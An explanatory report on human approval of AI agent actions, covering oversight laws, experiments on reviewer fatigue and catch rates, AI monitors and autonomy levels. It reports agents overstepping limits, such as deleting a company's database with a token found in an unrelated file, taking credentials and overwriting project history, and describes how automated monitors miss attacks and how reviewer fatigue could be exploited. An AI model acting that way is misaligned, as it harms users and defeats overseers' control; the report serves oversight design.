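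The law is a good example of a rule based on action. It focuses on decisions against the patient, where an error can be irreversible and the person affected has the strongest claim to a human explanation. An insurer's agent can still sort documents or schedule calls without approval. The law also requires the person who approves a decision to have relevant expertise, a requirement many approval rules omit.

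Its main weakness is that it sets no minimum time for each review, so a physician could be as rushed as the clerk with 400 payments. An inspector can object on the basis of the statute's duty to consider individual circumstances, but it is difficult to prove that someone did not really consider a file.

### The use of force

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. This makes it looser than a human-in-the-loop rule, though people often describe it as one.

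Most of the human decisions come earlier. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military uses them, and commanders decide where and when to activate them. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, such as a ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The crew may have only seconds to respond, and the exemption covers only systems that target objects, not people. The department's deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. As an internal policy, the directive is easier to change than a statute.

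Of these fields, nuclear weapons have the strictest commitment to human decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence authorisation act for 2025, as a statement of policy without penalties. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

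A president who learns of an attack might have only minutes to decide, less time than an insurer gets for a routine request. The commitment requires a human decision despite the delay because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and the missile couldn't be recalled. The word "informing" is also important because a president who gets a false warning from a machine could start a war by mistake, even if the decision is the president's own.

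### When action is too fast for approval

Load balancing, order routing and missile defence happen too fast for a person to approve each action, so people decide beforehand by setting limits that the system cannot exceed. This puts a human in command rather than in the loop. Human control then depends mostly on the limits, so they have to meet some conditions.

The limits have to take effect before the harm occurs. Knight's monitoring tool reported positions only after the trades had gone through, and staff could not keep up. The limits should also work independently of the agent. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report from the international standards bodies that covers using safety functions without AI to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, such as a valve that opens at a fixed pressure whatever the agent does. A person should have to approve any change to the limits. Otherwise an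 agent could raise its own trading limit and then make a trade that the old limit would have blocked.

Operators also need a fallback for when an AI system is stopped. CISA recommends conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for when to switch. Manual control works only if staff still know how to run the plant, and the agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose those skills.

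Regulators should be careful about accepting speed as a reason to skip human approval. A power grid has to respond in milliseconds because of physics, but there was no need to delete PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Many agents act quickly only because their operators want them to. A sensible rule would exempt an action from approval only if waiting would cause serious harm, and would require automatic limits in place of approval.

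### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana was one of the first states to legislate on AI that controls critical infrastructure. The governor signed the law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The law does not require shutdowns, although the tracker still lists the bill under a title about "requiring shutdowns".

Montana's bill, as first introduced, would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of critical infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. It would also have required a fallback plan, reviewed and tested every year, so that a facility could keep running without the AI (Montana Legislature, 2025). Amendments removed both requirements.

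Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) still requires an operator whose facility is wholly or partly controlled by a "critical" AI system to consider a recognised framework and develop a reasonable risk management policy. The operator does not need the policy until after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act took effect on signing and sets no penalty. The same duty appears in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

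The Act uses both a sector test and something like an action test. The facility has to count as critical infrastructure, and the AI has to make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act never defines. The Act also excludes narrow procedural tasks, so an operator could argue that it doesn't cover an agent that only opens and closes valves.

The rest of the Act requires any restriction by Montana's government on the private use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A state agency or county that wanted to require human approval for AI in power stations would have to meet that test. It might succeed, since the Act accepts protecting the public as a compelling interest, but it would have the burden of proof. A later legislature could also amend the Act.

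### California's SB 833 and SB 1011

California came closer to requiring human approval by law. SB 833, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required state agencies that use AI to operate or control access to critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the system in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. Each agency would also have had to designate and train at least one employee to run this process and assess the system every year. The bill did not cover private companies, which run much of the state's infrastructure.

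The bill passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 and an Assembly committee by 15 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025), and then stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which held it again on 13 August 2026. It is effectively dead because the deadline for passing bills in the two-year session was 31 August, though CalMatters still labels it "In Progress".

SB 833 would have required approval of every plan or action, whether trivial or dangerous. To address this breadth, the bill let an agency review the system's actions periodically instead if its own oversight staff found that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive". An earlier draft had allowed an exception only for existing systems that a pause would destabilise. The later wording would have let an agency use periodic review even for dangerous actions if its staff found that approval met the disruption standard.

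After SB 833 stalled, McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011 (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The bill covered electricity and gas utilities, including private ones. It called for human review and approval of high-risk or safety-sensitive AI, according to the analysis in California Legislature's *SB 1011*. This combined the two definitions more sensibly, since the sector determined who had to comply and the risk determined which AI needed approval. McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), so neither of his bills became law.

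## How well human overseers catch errors

Whether human approval is worthwhile depends heavily on *c*, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. In three 2026 experiments on approving an agent's actions, *c* ranged from about 5% to about 76%. Reviewers did worst when they had already answered many requests and few requests were harmful. Those conditions are probably usual in practice.

Even a poor reviewer can be worth paying when the stakes are high enough. In the earlier example of requests to delete a database, a reviewer who caught only 5% of mistakes would still save an average of $100 per request. But the other 95% of mistakes would go through, so a legislature shouldn't count on such a reviewer as its main safeguard.

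### Research from before AI agents

Most of the older research concerns software that gives an official a prediction to accept or reject, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that require or recommend this kind of oversight. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial American risk-scoring tools.

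Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Where the policies mention evidence at all, they usually cite it to warn that people rely too much on algorithms. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they give agencies a false sense of security and let them blame an official for a faulty algorithm.

Green also opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify it in writing and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then review and approve this justification. Requiring evidence would suit AI agents well, since an operator can measure how many bad requests its reviewers refuse.

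*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, a small effect). The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination outperformed both people and AI alone when people were the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

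Approving an agent's request is a decision task, so these results are discouraging, and more so as agents improve. But the experiments mostly measured overall performance, whereas an approval rule is meant to stop rare and very harmful errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worthwhile if they prevent one disaster. The AI systems in these experiments are also several generations old.

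### Three experiments on approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

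These testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and a developer responsible for a live database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also had a reason to publish an unflattering number, because it was explaining why an automated check would replace most manual approvals. Still, the command was meant to be obvious, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

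Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found much better results. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent put raw invoice rows into a file and asked permission to send it. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing how the agent had made the file. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

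| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

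Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step only reorganised that information and may not have helped, since the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points with an uncertainty range that included zero. With the better screens, reviewers also took about twice as long as with the short description, found the work more demanding and refused slightly more legitimate requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers using either of the fuller screens let through 7 of 30. This matters for agents because the important step in a long task can be far from the one that needs approval.

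The third experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They spent about 142 seconds on the whole simulated day, or roughly eight seconds per action.

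Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures were probably reasonable. Thirty of 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but few people would mind. Other approvals are harder to excuse. Twelve participants let the agent read their recent bank transactions, and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

The catch rates in the three experiments differ so much partly because harmful requests were much rarer in one of them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, while harmful requests made up 7 of 18 in Yan's experiment and 6 of 12 in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. People who keep finding harmful requests have a reason to keep looking. The participants, prompts and tasks also differed, so this comparison cannot prove that rarity was the cause. But someone reviewing a fairly reliable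 agent also sees few harmful requests, and would probably catch a smaller share of them than the 60–76% caught in the other two experiments.

### Approval fatigue in everyday use

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. It differs from automation bias, which can affect even a rested reviewer with only one request to consider. The two reinforce each other, since a tired person has more reason to trust the machine.

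Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a later Anthropic post puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show how well users catch errors, because if 99% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. It is more informative that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but they evidently read plans more carefully than commands.

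Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without approval, and almost all of those rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode with no permission checks. So an inspector who found an approval feature in the software would still have to check whether the operator's staff had switched it off.

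*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work on users' files. Gaps in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

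Operators should be careful about treating past approvals as permission for future actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also says that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. A reviewer may therefore have to recognise and refuse the same harmful goal several times, and one mistaken approval is enough for the agent to proceed.

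Attackers could exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. If an attacker makes an agent send 200 dull requests before a harmful one, a tired reviewer may approve the harmful request even if it isn't very convincing.

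#### How experienced users supervise

People change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching for trouble (being "on the loop").

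The Decoder, a technology news site, is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often and leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The interruption rate is also a weak measure of safety, because people interrupt for many reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the experienced users caught or missed.

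The same study examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. These figures are somewhat reassuring about how much supervision agents need, but Claude made the classifications itself, from limited information. Human involvement was also less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), probably in part because long tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one.

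### Loss of skill

Reviewers can miss errors because they are tired, which rest can cure, but also because they have lost the knowledge needed to recognise them. The best-known recent evidence of this loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

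The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. The AI also only highlighted images and did not act on its own. But a six-point fall within months, among doctors who had each done thousands of examinations, is worrying for any plan that relies on experts to take over from an agent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight weakens the abilities it requires. They start from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on what she called an irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, but they still have to handle the rare, difficult cases, for which they are least prepared. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because overseers have to follow a plan, a stream of tool requests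 and the agent's explanations while doing their own work.

They also describe a less familiar problem, a potential feedback loop, but don't show that it has happened. Developers often train and evaluate models on signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers may end up training agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. An agent might even learn which failures people tend to miss.

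The position paper's evidence about agents consists largely of early studies and users' own accounts. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives the user a document to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The first reply seems stronger. Still, experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is at least weak evidence that people adapt somewhat.

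Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction at important moments.** Reviewers might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state which assumption their approval rests on.
- **Better use of attention.** The operator decides in advance which actions need a person, and groups related actions so that the reviewer sees them together.
- **Monitoring of reviewers.** The operator checks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information.
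- **Training and practice.** Staff regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Limits on workload.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Better roles.** The reviewer knows the subject, gains nothing from approving the action and has no output target that rewards haste.

Mitchell and colleagues draw these remedies from research on automation and human–computer interaction but do not test them on people who oversee agents. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

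### How many actions a person should review

Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions an hour, and six of them are harmful. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each action, they need five person-hours for every hour the agent runs. If they catch 70% of the harmful actions, 1.8 still get through per hour (6 × 0.3).

Now suppose software ranks the actions by risk and a person reviews only the top 30, which takes 15 minutes. Suppose also that the 30 include five of the six harmful actions, and that the reviewer catches 90% of those because they have more energy for each one. On average, 1.5 harmful actions then get through, one that the software missed and 0.5 that the reviewer missed. The operator gets slightly better protection with a twentieth of the work.

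The saving in time is secure, but the improvement in safety is fragile:

| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Share of those caught | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 6 | 70% | 1.8 |
| 30 riskiest | 5 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 30 riskiest | 5 | 70% | 2.5 |
| 30 riskiest | 4 | 90% | 2.4 |
| 30 riskiest | 4 | 100% | 2.0 |

The ranking software matters most. If it puts only four of the six harmful actions on the list, even a perfect reviewer lets more harm through than the reviewers who checked everything. If it finds five, the reviewer has to catch more than 84% of them for the short list to be safer. In general, the short list is safer when

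*f* × *c*₂ > *c*₁,

where *f* is the share of harmful actions that make the list, *c*₂ is the share of listed harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *c*₁ is the share that reviewers catch when they check everything.

It is generous to assume that people could keep catching 70% of harmful actions while reviewing 600 actions an hour. Five reviewers sharing the work would each reach their 50th request after 25 minutes. If they then did as badly as Anthropic's testers, they would catch about 5% of harmful actions and miss about 5.7 of the six each hour. A reviewer with a short list would catch more, even if both the reviewer and the software ranking the actions were mediocre. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point by comparing a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second can be less safe, because the person uses up attention on routine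 requests and has too little left for the dangerous one. However, the paper relies on modelling and doesn't measure people's fatigue.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Sandboxes can reduce the number of requests. Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. A similar cut in the example would leave 96 requests an hour, which one person could review in 48 minutes. The prompts removed are mostly ones where a mistake would do little damage outside the sandbox. But Anthropic did not report whether its staff read the remaining 16% more carefully.

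Yan's experiment provides some evidence that reviewers might not catch a larger share of errors when they have less to review. In one version, a model filtered the actions almost ideally, handling eight safe ones by itself and sending the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who reviewed everything. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a reviewer whose catch rate does not rise when the list gets shorter. However, the simulated day was too brief to tire anyone, so the experiment could not show the main benefit of a shorter list, which is reduced fatigue.

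Yan also tested rules that people set in advance. Participants chose whether the agent could spend money, send or publish information, delete things, and read private data always, never, or only after asking. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules.

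Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is flawed because those who chose "never" did not see the requests they would have refused, but the overall loss of protection does not depend on that comparison. That loss suggests that an operator should have an expert write firm limits instead of expecting each user to write good ones.

The operator can also improve what it asks people to approve. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so a person might do more good by reviewing a plan before work starts, as long as something else checks that the agent follows it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a feature of Amazon's agent service that hands control back to a person, who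 can correct the details of an action before it runs. Correcting details takes more thought than clicking "approve", so this feature is probably best for a few important actions.

### Training and planted errors

Training has the weakest evidence. None of the three experiments on agents tested it, and the people who missed 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were professional testers. Teaching reviewers about automation bias doesn't give them more time or better information. Regular practice without AI seems more promising because it addresses the loss of skill that the Polish study found. However, an operator would have to keep paying staff to do work that its agents could do.

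Operators could at least test whether training or any other measure had worked by planting known mistakes in the stream of requests and recording whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed mistake could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind, and it revealed far more about how well reviewers catch errors than the 97% approval rate did. It also shows that an operator can run such a test safely by changing only the text that the reviewer sees.

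A test like this needs a lot of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. An operator could get a useful figure for a whole team much sooner than for one person. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may start to focus on scoring well. They might learn what the planted errors look like and miss the real ones. Planted errors could also give reviewers a reason to stay alert, since they make bad requests less rare, but this is a guess that someone should test.

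### Review by another AI model

An operator can also have a second AI model check the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest. After a block, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

In Anthropic's experiment, this automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that it had allowed. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

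The automated check does worse on subtler cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer who knew the project might well have understood the request better.

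False alarms seem manageable. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block two or three of the 600 actions each hour in the example. If it also missed 17% of the six harmful actions, about one would get through. That is better than either form of human review in the calculation, and it uses no reviewer time. But the errors in a real company might be quite different from those in Anthropic's tests.

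Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the sessions.

A checking model can share the agent's blind spots, especially when one company makes both. An agent might also persuade it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by hiding the agent's explanations from the checking model, which sees only the user's messages and the actions themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks designed to defeat it. The check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

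Software checks can also help human reviewers without replacing them. The fourth screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues is meant to use a monitor that records where each file's contents came from, so a person can see that an attachment contains raw invoice data. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, it cut the share of harmful actions that one agent completed from 43.3% to 5.0%. But a violation the monitor misses never appears in the summary, and a reviewer who trusts the summary is unlikely to look for it.

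Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible, since the checking model misses some dangerous actions and a specialist who sees a few requests a day may do much better than a tired tester. A law for critical sectors would rely most on such specialists, for example an engineer who approves a handful of major changes at a power station, but none of the three experiments tested them.

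## Limiting an agent's autonomy by level

Operators already choose how often an agent has to stop and ask a person, and their choices vary widely. A legislature could make these choices more consistent by sorting agents into levels and setting duties for each level, such as outside testing for the most independent agents. Carmakers and lawmakers have had a similar scale for automated driving for more than a decade. How well such a scale would work for agents depends mostly on what its levels measure.

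### Capability, autonomy and authority

People may call an agent "autonomous" because it is skilled, because nobody supervises it, or because it has wide access. These are separate properties. Capability is what a model can do, autonomy is what it does without human involvement, and authority is what its operator allows it to access.

Suppose a manufacturer uses the same model in two deployments. A payments agent holds the credentials for the company's bank account and can send any sum to anyone, but a clerk has to approve each transfer. A filing agent sorts scanned invoices into folders all night with nobody watching, but it can open only those folders and has no network connection. The two agents have the same capability, but the payments agent has much more authority and much less autonomy.

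The company can also change each property independently. Removing the clerk would raise the payments agent's autonomy, giving the filing agent the bank credentials would raise its authority, and installing a better model would raise the capability of both. The company could create the most dangerous combination, high autonomy with high authority, by removing one approval step.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a choice, since even a very capable agent can consult its user before every action. They distinguish it from what they call agency, which depends largely on an agent's tools and so is close to authority. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives agency its own five-level scale and adds that whether anyone can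 undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. For example, a clerk's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

Companies already distinguish between what employees are able to do and what they have permission to do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil, where they all work, applies this distinction to AI agents. Reviewers first rate an agent's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. They then lower the level until the risk is acceptable, and if no level is acceptable, the developers have to redesign the agent. The company rated one of its data engineering agents as highly capable but deliberately gave it less autonomy than that rating allowed. The right level also depends on where the agent is used. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, points out that a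 system fit to run by itself in a warehouse may not be fit to do so in a care home.

The three properties are partly linked, because a capable agent may gain authority that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did this when they obtained Hugging Face's credentials. The agent at PocketOS needed no such skill, because it found a powerful token in an unrelated file. A regulator should therefore count everything an agent can reach in practice as part of its authority, including credentials its operator has forgotten.

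### Five levels defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues base their levels on what the user does. To show that design alone can change an agent's level, they use the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
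| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent agree a plan and divide the work. The agent summarises reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads the research but asks which areas to explore and whether its sources are reliable. The user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. |
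| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources, data and methods. It asks only when it is stuck, for example at a login screen, or when it needs approval for a consequential action. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read its logs and shut it down. |

They think L1 suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and L4 suits tasks with many small decisions. They write that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it could make sense in a closed environment where the agent cannot affect the outside world, or where a person's involvement would make the result worse.

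An agent that needs a person's approval only for consequential actions is at L4, the second most autonomous level on this scale. A law that required human approval for high-impact actions would still let an agent do nearly everything else alone. Banning L4 would be much stricter than most proposals for human approval.

The numbers also mean different things on different scales. At level 4 on ExxonMobil's scale, people set goals and limits but do not approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) places agents that wait for approval at A2 and reserves A4 for agents that can delegate work to others. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes several other scales. A statute therefore has to describe each level in words, because "level 4" alone would leave a court to guess which scale the legislature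 meant.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. After running its own tests, the body would issue a digital certificate that other developers and agents could read.

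Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A developer that added a tool that could edit a database would have to renew the certificate, although minor changes might go through a faster procedure.

The proposed test begins with the agent working alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. The agent's level depends on how much human involvement it needed. This should work for an agent that stops and waits for people. But an agent that performs poorly and never waits would also fail the round without help, and the test could then give it a low level even though nothing prevents it from acting alone. A regulator would learn more by leaving the agent's requests unanswered and seeing whether it went ahead anyway.

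Certificates would be useful to buyers, who can rarely test an agent's autonomy themselves. A hospital could ask for an agent certified no higher than L3 and expect it to consult staff as it works. But buyers would learn little from the certificate about how much harm the agent could do, since an agent that consults its user at every step might still have access to the payroll system. Feng and colleagues point out, in discussing safety tests, that an L4 agent may be about as risky as an L5 agent if a user can let it proceed with one simple approval. Outside research on agent design, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already includes their levels in a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves.

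### What the driving levels gave lawmakers

The best-known scale of this kind is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. It has six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, features such as adaptive cruise control do part of it, but the person is still the driver. A Level 3 feature does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person has to take over when asked. A Level 4 feature can also bring the car to safety by itself if something goes wrong, and a Level 5 feature can drive anywhere a typical driver could.

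SAE's levels of driving automation gave lawmakers a shared vocabulary. According to Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, the SAE committee saw from its start in 2011 that engineers, legislators and regulators would struggle to work together without common definitions. The levels also specify who is supposed to be driving, which a legislature has to know before it can decide whom to hold responsible. Some American states have used roughly the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 to define autonomous vehicles.

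The scale has also caused the most confusion at that boundary. The carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2022) complained in a letter to SAE that consumers and policymakers persistently confused Level 2 with higher levels, particularly over the driver's responsibility. Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) argues that the levels encouraged an attitude to Level 2 systems that played a small but real part in fatal Tesla crashes. This is one commentator's opinion, and it would be hard to test.

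Technology and Society also blames the levels for the public's confusion and cites survey evidence that people are unsure whether they can already buy a "self-driving" car. But the wording of surveys may cause some of this confusion. Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) criticises a study for asking about "self-driving" cars, a term that J3016 rejects because people use it to mean different things.

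In J3016, a level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car could use Level 2 assistance on a highway and Level 4 automated parking at the end of the trip. Another common mistake is to give the whole car a level, as the Iowa transport department's guide *Levels of Driving Automation* does when it refers to "level 1 or level 2 vehicles". SAE International also states that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, although the numbers look like a ranking.

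For anyone regulating agents, the most important problem is that manufacturers assign the levels themselves. SAE says no complete set of tests can verify a feature's level, so the level reflects what the manufacturer intended. A Level 3 feature remains at Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over falls asleep while it is driving. Defining levels by intent is reasonable for a vocabulary, and SAE stresses that the standard imposes no requirements and does not judge whether a feature is safe. But it would be a poor basis for duties on agents, because a company could avoid stricter duties by claiming that it intended users to read every request.

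Agents also vary much more than cars in the harm they can do. Cars with a Level 4 feature can all injure people in roughly the same ways. An L5 agent that writes reports may be harmless, while an L2 agent connected to a power grid could cause a blackout. A scale for agents therefore has to account for their authority, which the driving levels did not need to do.

### Four ways to write levels into law

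#### An authority ladder

Gleb Tsipursky, the consultant who wants safeguards to rise with an agent's authority, set out a version for US federal agencies in September 2026 in an opinion article, FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. It has three steps:

1. **Advisory AI** reads approved information and proposes something, but a person acts on it. Ordinary privacy, accuracy and review rules are enough.
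2. **Bounded agents** take reversible actions in tightly limited environments. They get short-lived credentials and only the access they need, their actions are logged in full, and they need approval before crossing into more important systems.
3. **Consequential agents** run code in live systems, reach sensitive networks, send messages outside the agency without review, alter important records or make decisions with serious effects. Before granting this authority, an agency should have independent evaluations, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, a fast way to revoke credentials and a tested plan for incidents.

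Every agent would come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, network and data access, rights to run code, ability to communicate externally and the actions it can take without approval. Contracting officers and agencies' chief information officers would have to approve any increase in the agent's authority.

The ladder's main advantage is that the government could start using it through its purchasing rules, without a new statute. Writing the statement would also require someone to look for problems before the agent starts work. A person who had to list every credential PocketOS's agent could reach might have found the token the agent later used to delete the database.

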